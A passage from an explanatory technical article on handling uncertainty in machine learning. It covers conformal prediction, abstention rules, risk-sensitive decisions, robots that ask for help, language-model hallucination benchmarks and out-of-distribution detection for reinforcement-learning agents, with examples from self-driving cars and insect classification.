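where a is the target, *error* is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

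To derive the long-run guarantee, add up the updates over T steps. If a₁ is the starting level, then

a_(T+1) = a₁ + γ(aT − number of errors),

and therefore

|error rate − a| = |a_(T+1) − a₁| / (γT).

The level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it makes no error and the level rises. Above 1, it returns an empty set, so it makes an error and the level falls. No step is larger than γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The gap between the error rate and the target is then at most

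(the larger of a₁ and 1 − a₁, plus γ) / (γT).

The argument uses no probability, so it holds for any sequence, even one that an adversary chooses. With a₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the gap is at most 181/T, or about 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000.

The guarantee covers only the average error rate over time, so errors may cluster. Adaptive conformal inference reacts to misses, but with the settings above it could take 23 misses in a row for the level to fall below 0, or 112 if a long easy period had raised the level to 0.5. A car that meets fog after months of clear weather might make most of its errors in the first few minutes.

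A larger step size shortens this delay, but *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that it can make the method oscillate and the coverage unstable. Later variants run several step sizes in parallel and favour those that have recently done best, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains. Long-run coverage helps little in choosing between settings. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared 343 settings of a related method in a simulation with a 90 percent target. All of them had coverage between 90.1 and 90.9 percent, although their intervals differed in width. The paper also describes how, after an abrupt change, the intervals from settings that adapt slowly can miss the true value too often for a long time.

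Gibbs and Candès tested their method on predictions of how much share prices would vary from day to day. They showed results for four of 12 shares, chosen because ordinary conformal prediction clearly failed on them. The ordinary method did badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90 percent. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, and 21 misses in a row, about a month of trading, would lower that average by only about 4 percentage points.

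The method also needs the true answer after every prediction. For share prices, the answer is available the next day, but in the stream survey a specialist would have to identify every specimen, which is the work the classifier was meant to save. For a car, the correct label for an object may be available only after a collision, or never.

Even the long-run guarantee fails when novel classes appear, because the proof assumes that a set listing every label contains the true one. If 30 percent of the objects in the nets are twigs and other things without a label, the level keeps falling. Every prediction set then lists all 54 insect groups, and 30 percent of the sets are still wrong.

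## Choosing an action when the prediction may be wrong

Adaptive conformal inference corrects its errors only after it receives the right answers. A self-driving car has to choose an action before then, when its prediction may be wrong and the object may have no label.

### When declining costs less than guessing

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstaining in 1970, and Dietterich starts from it in the 2021 lecture on rejection. Suppose a wrong label costs C, declining to give a label costs c, and a right label costs nothing. If the best label is right with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p)C on average. The system should therefore decline when

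1 − p > c / C.

In the stream survey, suppose a wrong label does ten times as much harm as taking up a specialist's time. The system then refers a specimen to a specialist whenever the chance of error is above 10 percent. It labels a specimen that is 95 percent likely to be a particular stonefly, and refers one that is split 60–40 between two.

Some errors are more harmful than others, so the lecture also covers a table with a separate penalty for each kind of mistake and refusal. With two labels, a program can search calibration data for the best pair of thresholds. In 2021, Dietterich listed the same task with many labels as an open problem. It is difficult because the predicted probabilities are unreliable. If they were accurate, the program could calculate the average penalty for each option and choose the option with the lowest.

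Chow's rule also relies on accurate probabilities, and a novel input can make them badly wrong. If a network gives a twig a 0.998 probability of being a stonefly, the system calculates an expected loss of 0.02 for accepting that label, compared with 1 for asking a specialist. It accepts the label, and the actual loss is 10. Choosing the threshold from calibration data does not prevent this, because those data only measure how often confident labels are right for familiar insects.

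The calculation leaves out the probability r that the input is novel. The label is right only if the input is familiar and the classifier has identified it correctly, so the probability that the label is right is (1 − r)p. With p = 0.998, an r of 0.1 is enough to make the system decline. But estimating r requires some idea of what novel inputs look like, and an anomaly score is only a rough substitute for r.

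A network can also learn which images to reject. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, trains a classifier together with a second output that rejects images, and the user chooses what share of images it should classify. The network then learns to distinguish only the images it will classify. Dietterich concluded that this works better than putting a threshold on an ordinary classifier's probabilities. However, the network learns to reject difficult images of known classes, and its training includes no objects outside those classes, such as twigs.

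### Preparing for the worst label in the set

A system can also choose an action from a prediction set, without using exact probabilities. For each action, it finds the largest loss that any label in the set would cause. It then takes the action whose largest loss is smallest.

Suppose a car sees an unclear object in its lane. The losses below are invented.

| Object | Keep speed | Slow down | Stop |
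|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Pedestrian | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| Something unlisted | 100 | 50 | 8 |

If the set is {bag}, the car keeps its speed. If it is {bag, pedestrian}, the largest losses are 100 for keeping speed, 4 for slowing down and 6 for stopping, so the car slows down.

Minimising the average loss can lead to a different choice from the worst-case rule. If the object is a bag with probability 0.99 and a pedestrian with probability 0.01, the average loss is 1 for keeping speed and about 2 for slowing down. A car that minimised the average loss would keep its speed and hit a pedestrian in one of every 100 such cases. The worst-case rule avoids this only if the prediction set includes the pedestrian. With a = 0.1, a label this improbable might well be left out of the set.

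Now suppose the object is someone on a Onewheel, which has no label. If the set is {pedestrian}, the car slows down, with a predicted loss of 4, but the actual loss is 50 because the rider is much faster than a pedestrian. If the set is {pedestrian, something unlisted}, the largest losses for the three actions are 100, 50 and 8, so the car stops, which is the action with a largest loss of 8.

When the prediction set is empty, there are no labels from which to find each action's worst case, so the rule cannot rank the actions or favor a cautious one. The designer must either choose a fallback action for empty sets or add a row for unlisted objects.

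The losses in that row are guesses about objects that nobody has described. A pessimistic designer might reason that stopping could also cause a fatal collision from behind, and enter 100 for every action. All three actions would then tie whenever the set contained the unlisted entry. The entry is useful only if the designer believes that some actions are safer than others for most unfamiliar objects. It must also be absent from most sets, or the car will keep stopping for plastic bags. The table also leaves out any consequences that the designer didn't think of.

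### Why prediction sets suit a cautious decision maker

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that one kind of cautious decision maker can choose actions from prediction sets without losing useful information, even though a set contains less information than a full list of probabilities.

They write outcomes as utilities, where higher is better. Their decision maker chooses an action for each input x and promises a minimum utility, v(x). The promise must hold with probability at least 1 − a, and the decision maker aims for the highest possible average promise. An action's *value at risk* for a single input is the highest utility it reaches with probability 1 − a.

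The paper's first result is that, if a is below 0.5, the worst-case rule gives the best guarantee available to someone who knows only that the prediction sets have coverage 1 − a.

The second result is that even someone who knows the exact probabilities loses nothing by using prediction sets, as long as the sets are designed for the decision. Such a set can be built from the best possible action and promise for each input by including every label for which that action does at least as well as promised. The set then contains the true label exactly when the promise holds, so its coverage is at least 1 − a. The action's worst case over the set is also at least as good as the promise. Conversely, any sets with coverage 1 − a give valid promises through the worst-case rule.

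In practice, the exact probabilities are unknown. Kiyani and colleagues' method, *risk-averse calibration*, builds the prediction sets from a network's estimated probabilities and adjusts one number using calibration data. If the data are exchangeable, the guarantees then hold with probability 1 − a, no matter how poor the estimates are.

They tested it on chest X-rays, with this table of utilities:

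| Condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

For the set {normal, COVID-19}, the lowest utilities of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the worst-case rule selects the last action, ordering more tests. It selects the same action for every set with two or more labels, so in this example it works as a rule for abstaining.

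The comparison method used calibrated probabilities to choose the action with the highest average utility. It took no action for more than 60 percent of the patients with COVID-19. With a = 0.02, risk-averse calibration reduced that share to below 10 percent and lowered average utility by less than 5 percent. In a second test, on film recommendations with a = 0.05, risk-averse calibration recommended 75 percent fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell by 15 percent.

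The comparison method did poorly partly because of the utility table. If a patient has COVID-19 with probability p and is otherwise normal, taking no action has an average utility of 10(1 − p), and ordering more tests has an average utility of 4 + 4p. Taking no action therefore has the higher average utility until p reaches about 43 percent. If the table had set the utility of ignoring COVID-19 at −50 instead of 0, that threshold would have been about 9 percent. A more realistic table could have provided some of the caution that the worst-case rule provides.

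The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. The optimal design can raise the average promise by placing its allowed failures on inputs for which no action is reliably good. For a car, those may be the most dangerous scenes. Kiyani and colleagues say their results should extend to separate guarantees for each group of inputs, true label or action, but leave most of this to future work.

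They also assume a known utility for every action and label, and a fixed list of labels. If a fraction π of inputs have no correct label on that list, the guarantee covers only about (1 − π)(1 − a) of all inputs.

### Limiting the average loss

A prediction set either contains the true label or does not, but many losses are a matter of degree. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal guarantee to average losses. Suppose a single setting controls how cautious the system is, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The program picks the least cautious setting for which

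(total loss on the n calibration examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a.

The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the new example. The expected loss on that example is at most a if the data are exchangeable, more caution never increases any loss, and the most cautious setting always meets the target. In a test on images of growths in the gut, the loss was the share of each growth that the program failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10 percent, the loss averaged 9.87 percent over 1,000 random splits of the data.

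The car example violates the second condition, because stopping for a plastic bag is worse than driving on. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when this condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. To fix this, they replace each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. In the car's table, this makes the loss for a bag 6 whatever the car does, so the method could not guarantee an average loss below 6. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on *stability*, which roughly means that one example has little effect on the chosen setting. Some procedures are stable even without the second condition. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve any valid procedure of this type. It still assumes that the most cautious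 action always meets the target, but with an unfamiliar object there may be no action that does.

### The worst part of the distribution

Value at risk ignores how bad the outcomes beyond its threshold are. If a guarantee fails 2 percent of the time, the failures could be dented bumpers or deaths. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level β accounts for severity because it is the mean of the worst fraction β of outcomes. Dietterich gives the example of a conservation policy that has a good expected reward, but under which the species goes extinct 25 percent of the time. If those are the worst outcomes, CVaR at β = 0.25 is the mean reward over only the cases where the species goes extinct.

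Dietterich's 2017 article compares two policies for an agent that makes a series of decisions. Under the first, most total rewards were high, but there was a long tail of low ones, and the worst tenth averaged 3.06. The second policy maximised that average, which is the CVaR at β = 0.1. It raised the average to 3.94, but it lost a significant share of the high rewards.

This kind of caution also protects against some errors in the model. Yinlam Chow (not the Chow of the 1970 rule), Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that CVaR equals the expected reward when an adversary can distort the model's transition probabilities. At each step, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor. The new probabilities must add to 1, and the product of the factors along any sequence of states must not exceed 1/β.

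A choice between two routes shows how this works. Route A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 there is an accident and the reward is 0. Route B always gives 8. Route A has the higher mean, 9.5. But with β = 0.1, accidents make up half of route A's worst tenth of outcomes, so its CVaR is 5 and the cautious agent takes route B. The adversary gets the same number by multiplying the probability of an accident by 10, from 0.05 to 0.5, which lowers the expected reward to 5. If the true probability is 0.3 because of ice that the model underestimates, route A's expected reward is 7, still above its CVaR of 5.

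The budget of 1/β covers the whole sequence of decisions. If the budget is 10 and the adversary uses a factor of 5 at the first step, only a factor of 2 is left for the rest. Without such a limit, the worst could happen at every step, and Dietterich notes that planning against an unlimited adversary often gives very poor solutions. But the limit complicates planning, because the best action depends on how much of the budget is left. The algorithm developed by Chow and colleagues therefore includes the remaining budget in the state. They tested it by planning paths on a grid with thousands of states.

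The adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so if the model gives an accident on route A a probability of zero, the adversary cannot raise it. Route A then appears certain to give 10, and the cautious agent chooses it just as an ordinary one would. A very small probability provides hardly more protection. If the model puts the accident at 1 in 10,000, the adversary can raise that only to 1 in 1,000, and route A's CVaR is 9.99.

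A designer could add a disaster called "something else" to every action's possible outcomes, with a small probability that the adversary could increase. This would help the agent choose between actions only if the disaster's probability or harm differed between them, and to set those differences the designer would need to know which actions are more exposed to surprises. Dietterich therefore lists CVaR among the methods for *known* unknowns.

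The size of a model's errors may also depend on what the agent does, for instance if it drives into places where the model is less accurate. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) introduces NCVaR, a variant of CVaR for errors that depend on the agent's decisions.

### A robot that asks for help

Instead of choosing a cautious action by itself, a system can ask a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a robot planner called KnowNo that uses prediction sets to decide when to do so. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

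1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each of the five letters a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a conformal threshold, which it sets using 400 example scenarios with known answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and if the right answer is E, the person supplies the missing step.

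For a task with several steps, the calibration score is the lowest probability the language model assigns to any correct step. One threshold then covers the whole task, even though each action affects what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues tested the planner on real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75 percent. A wheeled robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 percent. The uncalibrated method in the table adds options, from the most probable down, until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. The team adjusted that total so that both methods chose correct plans equally often. All figures are percentages.

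| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Sorting food | Uncalibrated sets | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen | Uncalibrated sets | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62 | 51 | 0 |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both tests, but it needed help in most trials. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses, so it doesn't cover failures in execution, and in the kitchen the robot completed only 76 percent of tasks. GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, tended to be biased towards options D and E whatever they contained. With this model, KnowNo still chose correct plans 87 percent of the time, but it asked for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

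Option E is more useful than a "something else" label with no examples behind it, because the calibration scenarios can include cases where E is the right answer. But E means only that none of the four suggested steps is right. If the robot's camera misses the metal bowl, the description won't mention it, and the language model may confidently choose the wrong plan. Ren and colleagues call this the main limitation because their guarantee assumes that the text describes every relevant object. The guarantee also assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios and that the person always gives correct help. Someone who has never seen a Onewheel may not know how to advise the car, and the car may not have time to ask in traffic.

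### Language models that decline to answer

A language model can abstain by saying that it does not know. Whether it should depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, as in Chow's rule. If a test counts only correct answers, a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal, so the best strategy is always to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that tests AI models, argued that this kind of grading had encouraged models to make up facts. Its own test, AA-Omniscience, adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal, so guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

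The test has 3,000 questions in its current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm also reports a *hallucination rate*:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

This is roughly how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes very high rates for leading models in November 2025, when only four of 40 models had more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a large fall between two OpenAI models in September, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives much lower rates for Google's newest models. The table adds one figure for Claude Opus 5.5, from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and one for GPT-6.2 Astra, from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

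| Reported | Model | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 88 |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 64 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 51 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 4 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 59 |

The firm removed the easiest questions in October 2026, so the earlier figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones. Rates for models released within a few months of one another now range from 4 to 59 percent, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how developers train models to handle uncertainty.

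A low rate does not make a model the best choice for every purpose, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The overall scores, 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5, imply that Claude answered about 65 percent of questions correctly and 17 percent wrongly. Gemini answered about 59 percent correctly and 5 percent wrongly, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. If a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, Gemini is the better choice on these questions. If errors are easy to catch, Claude is better because it answers more questions correctly.

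## Reinforcement learners in unfamiliar states

An agent's mistakes affect the situations it encounters next, whereas the insect classifier can mislabel a twig without affecting the next specimen in the net. Suppose a car has learned to steer by imitating a careful driver, and on familiar roads it makes an error on 1 percent of time steps. If the errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of making at least one in 100 steps. An error leaves the car slightly out of position, where the careful driver rarely was. The training data therefore contain few examples of how to steer back, so a second error becomes more likely.

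Successive states in a drive, like other data from a single stream, are not exchangeable, so the conformal guarantees for single inputs don't apply to each step.

### Strange states and strange effects

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction between *sensory* and *semantic* anomalies. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes, for example by adding noise to a sensor. A semantic anomaly changes how the environment behaves, for example through different wind or gravity.

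A detector of unusual states checks only the current state s. The agent's success also depends on P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′, and this can change while s looks ordinary. A car on a thin layer of clear ice may get the same camera images and speed readings as on a dry road, even though braking slows it less. The detector flags nothing until the car has slid somewhere it does not normally go.

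To detect the ice earlier, the system needs a model of what its actions do. One approach is to train several neural networks on past experience to predict the next state. The system can then compute two scores. *Disagreement* is the variance of the networks' predictions. *Prediction error* is the gap between the predictions and the actual next state. In the invented example below, three networks predict a car's speed, in metres per second, after one second of braking.

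| Road | Predicted speeds | Actual speed | Disagreement | Smallest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 | 8 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Loose gravel, new to the networks | 8, 12, 14 | 11 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Invisible ice | 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 | 14 | 0.007 | 35 |

Disagreement between the networks can be computed before the car brakes, because it needs only their predictions. It reveals the gravel, which is visible on camera, but not the ice, where all three networks confidently predict what would happen on a dry road. Prediction error reveals the ice, but only after the car has started to brake. The table uses the smallest of the three errors, as a detector called PEDM does, so the score is high only if every prediction was wrong. This reduces false alarms, but the gravel gets a low score because one network happened to be nearly right.

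### Tests on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that fires its engines to land. The agent reads the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 normal runs. They then introduced nine kinds of fault, one at a time, a third of the way through runs of up to 500 steps. For seven of the faults, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC and its average delay in raising an alarm. If a detector never raised an alarm, its delay counted as 334 steps.

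| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of states | 0.997 | 0 |
| All movements amplified | Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.927 | 297 |
| Engine command stuck | Density of states | 0.919 | 45 |
| Movements gradually amplified | Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.697 | 323 |
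| Only the main engine's effect amplified | Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.636 | 334 |

The detectors caught corrupted sensors almost perfectly. They did worst on the last two faults, which leave individual states looking normal. A late reading is an ordinary state from an earlier moment. When only the main engine's effect changed, the best detector was not much better than guessing, and it never raised an alarm. The stuck engine shows that a detector of unusual states can sometimes catch a fault in the agent's actions, because the fault eventually pushes the craft into unusual states, though by then the craft may be hard to save.

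PEDM's delays are long partly because of its threshold. Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score from held-out normal data. PEDM scored faulty steps higher than normal ones, but seldom high enough to raise the alarm. When all movements were amplified, a detector using statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM, 0.899, but raised its alarm after 27 steps, while PEDM took 297. Small changes were also much harder to detect than large ones. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when the fault made each movement 2.2 times as large, but 0.608 when movements were only 15 percent larger.

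The comparison also showed that testing detectors on sequences can give misleading results. One detector, which measures how quickly similar runs diverge, seemed to work well, with an average AUROC of 0.901. But it scored 0.812 on runs with no fault, because its scores naturally rise late in a run, which is also when the faults occur. When Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run, the detector's average AUROC fell to 0.539.

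Simple detectors can do well on the easier faults. DEEDEE uses only two statistics for each sensor, the average of recent readings and the similarity of the latest reading to the others, and gives them to an isolation forest. An earlier method, DEXTER, used 794 statistics. Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE was about five percentage points more accurate on average than strong alternatives and needed about 600 times less computation. They suggest that many anomalies affect an agent's readings in similar, simple ways. This may not be true of faults tied to one action, since DEEDEE does not record which action the agent took. In the lander test, the detector based on statistics of recent readings had an AUROC of 0.489 when only the main engine had changed.

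### Searching ahead for novel states

A detector can also examine states that the agent has not reached yet. In the interview with Kumar, Dietterich described a plan for an agent that uses a learned model of itself and its environment to simulate several possible sequences of actions before it acts. The agent computes an anomaly score for each imagined state. If one scores as novel, the agent is about to enter a region where it is not competent to choose actions, so it should take a safety action and ask a person for help.

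If the search predicts that a car will reach an unfamiliar kind of road, the car can stop before it gets there. But the predictions come from the learned model, which does not account for the ice. The model predicts that the car will brake and come to rest a short distance ahead, which is a familiar state, so the search does not trigger a stop. Errors also build up as the search goes deeper, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next. A deep search may therefore flag states that the car would never reach, or miss ones that it would.

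### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, take a stricter approach, known as KWIK. A KWIK learner either makes a prediction or returns "I don't know", after which it observes the outcome. It must meet two conditions:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes is within a chosen tolerance of the truth.
- The number of times it returns "I don't know" stays below a fixed limit.

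The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. It therefore also holds when the agent's own actions determine the inputs and so break exchangeability.

For example, an agent might repeatedly choose among three routes. Each stretch of road has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After one trip along the middle route, the agent knows that the total cost was 13, that a stretch with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3, and that one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary learner might guess that all the weights are 1. This guess fits the data and gives an estimated cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so the agent takes the middle route forever.

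A KWIK learner determines which costs can be calculated from the data. The bottom route includes a stretch with features [0, 1, 1], which must cost 3 − 1 = 2 because [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0]. The bottom route therefore costs 14 whatever the weights are. The top route includes stretches with features [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the observed stretches can produce, so the learner returns "I don't know". The agent tries the top route and finds that it costs only 12.

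If the list of possible rules is finite, the learner can keep every rule that fits the data so far. It predicts only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise returns "I don't know". Suppose a bar has ten regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. There are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The outcome observed after each "I don't know" eliminates at least one pair, so the learner gives that answer at most 89 times.

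A learner that must never be wrong can have to say "I don't know" many times. Suppose a rule is true only when certain conditions, chosen from 40, all hold. A learner that may guess can find the rule with at most 41 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times. Random outcomes add to the number. To learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads, within 0.05 and with 95 percent confidence, the paper's coin-learning method needs 738 tosses.

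An agent that outputs "I don't know" also does not have to act cautiously. In the route example, Li, Littman and Walsh have the agent assume that an unknown stretch takes no time to cross, which encourages it to explore. That makes sense when the worst outcome is a slow trip. A car that assumed every unknown road was safe would seek out the roads where it is least competent. A safer agent could use the same signal to trigger a fallback action, but it would learn less.

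The most serious limitation is that the true rule must be on the learner's list. Suppose fights also break out whenever the local football team loses. Once the learner has narrowed its list to one pair, it may confidently predict no fight after a defeat. It can detect the mistake only after an outcome that no remaining rule can explain. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) allow the learner's best available model to be somewhat wrong. They show that such learners can still support efficient reinforcement learning, but learning can be much slower, even for simple problems.

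### Prediction intervals for a whole run

Whole runs can be exchangeable even though the steps within a run are not. If an agent follows a fixed policy and each run starts from a state drawn independently from the same distribution, the order of the runs carries no information. Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, use this to predict an agent's behaviour before a person lets it start. A *trajectory* is the full record of states, actions and rewards in one run. The method produces upper and lower curves for a quantity such as total reward so far, and the quantity should stay between them for the whole run.

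1. Use some of the trajectories to train a model that predicts a rough upper and lower limit for each time step, given the starting state.
2. For each remaining trajectory, measure how far the quantity strays outside these limits at each step t. Divide this by σₜ, the typical size of such excursions at that step, which a small separate set of trajectories provides.
3. Keep only the largest result for each of the n calibration trajectories, to get one score per run.
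4. Take the score in position (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Multiply it by σₜ and widen the limits by that amount at every step.

Each run now has a single score, so by the usual ranking argument, a new run stays between the curves at every step with probability at least 1 − a. Building a separate interval for each step would mean dividing the allowed error among them. With 50 steps and a = 0.1, each interval could have an error rate of only 0.002, which would require at least 499 calibration runs. It would also waste data, because a run that strays at one step usually strays at the next.

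Dietterich and Hostetler tested the method on two problems. In one, a policy with a limited budget removes tamarisk, an invasive tree, from a simulated river network over 50 time steps. In the other, a Blue team fights a Red team in the video game StarCraft 2, and Red receives an unknown number of reinforcements. They tried all 16 combinations of four error levels and four amounts of data, and allowed for sampling error when checking whether coverage met its target.

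| Method | Tamarisk, targets met | StarCraft, targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Rough limits only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Conformal curves | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Conformal curves with an extra safety margin | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The extra margin allows for an unlucky calibration set. Dietterich and Hostetler estimate that the method needs at least 500 trajectories to give reasonably tight curves.

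The guarantee holds on average over starting states, and in StarCraft the failures were concentrated in some of those states. With a = 0.1, the failure rate was significantly above 10 percent for 13 of the 21 starting states in which Blue had at least ten more units than Red. When 20 Blue units faced 7 Red ones, 37.7 percent of runs went outside the curves. A commander who looked only at the overall rate would trust the prediction too much in those battles. Dietterich and Hostetler recommend checking for such clusters and calibrating separately where they occur. They found little sign of clustering in the tamarisk problem.

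The curves could also serve as an alarm. If nothing has changed, a run leaves them with probability at most a, so leaving them is some evidence that the environment has changed. But the guarantee no longer applies if the environment changes, or if the agent's policy changes as it keeps learning. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) adapts conformal prediction to data in which each value depends on the one before. It doesn't need separate runs, but it assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time.

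### A car that switches controllers

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) combined a calibrated alarm with a fallback action in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*. Their system, SODA-MPC, drives a simulated car past a pedestrian crossing the road. It uses model predictive control, so it plans a path for the rest of the simulation, follows the first part and plans again about five times a second.

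Ten small neural networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the previous 14 positions. The system measures the spread of the ten predictions in the direction where they differ most. If the spread is below a threshold, the car plans around the average prediction. Otherwise, it ignores the predictions and avoids the pedestrian's *reachable set*, every place the pedestrian could get to at a top speed of 4.5 metres per second.

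Contreras and colleagues picked one random moment from each of 100 recorded walks, because moments from the same walk are not independent. They set the threshold at the 97th smallest of the 100 spreads, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 1 − 97/101, or about 4 percent. The networks had trained on the other moments of the same walks, which weakens the guarantee because the calibration moments may have resembled the training data more than a new pedestrian's walk would. The effect was small in the tests, where 12 of 270 checks on ordinary walks, or 4.4 percent, were false alarms.

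In ten of the 20 simulations, the pedestrian crossed normally. In the other ten, which the paper calls "insurance fraud", the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car.

- **SODA-MPC** never hit the pedestrian, and it got past the pedestrian in 60 percent of the normal crossings.
- **The networks' predictions alone** got the car past in 70 percent of the normal crossings but led to collisions when the pedestrian attacked.
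- **The reachable set alone** prevented collisions, but the car consistently failed to reach its destination.

An earlier conformal method, which puts a safety margin around each predicted position, also got past the pedestrian in 60 percent of normal crossings but had collisions in the attacks. Its margins were calibrated on ordinary pedestrians, so they were too small for one who ran at the car.

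The detector flagged 210 of the 230 checks made after the pedestrian turned, or 91.3 percent. All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the turn, so the delay was roughly half a second. This is a good result, but it comes from only ten attacks. A system that collided in a quarter of such attacks would still have about a 6 percent chance of avoiding a collision in all ten.

False alarms may be a bigger problem on a real road. At five checks a second, a 4 percent false-alarm rate means about one unnecessary switch every five seconds. Contreras and colleagues suggest ignoring isolated high scores and responding only to persistent ones, which would lengthen the delay. They also tested the detector on recorded city traffic with Trajectron++, a larger prediction model, flagging a pedestrian if any check crossed the threshold. This caught 91.7 percent of 230 artificially altered walks but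 also flagged 13.9 percent of 6,230 ordinary ones. This test measured only detection, because the car did not respond to the alarms.

### Choosing the fallback

An alarm helps only if the agent has something safer to do. Dietterich told Kumar that, in general, "removing energy from the system is a good idea." His example was Google's self-driving car, which had a backup system that slowed the car and pulled it over if the computers lost power. A slower car has more time to react and does less damage if it hits something.

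He also gave a case in which the rule fails. The unidentified object in the road may be a blanket of snow on an icy day. Whether to brake then depends on the ice and on whether the drivers behind can stop in time. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 16 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 115 metres on ice, assuming friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.1. Hard braking on ice may also make the car skid. For some machines, the rule is wrong even in good conditions. The simulated lander would crash if it switched off its engines at every alarm.

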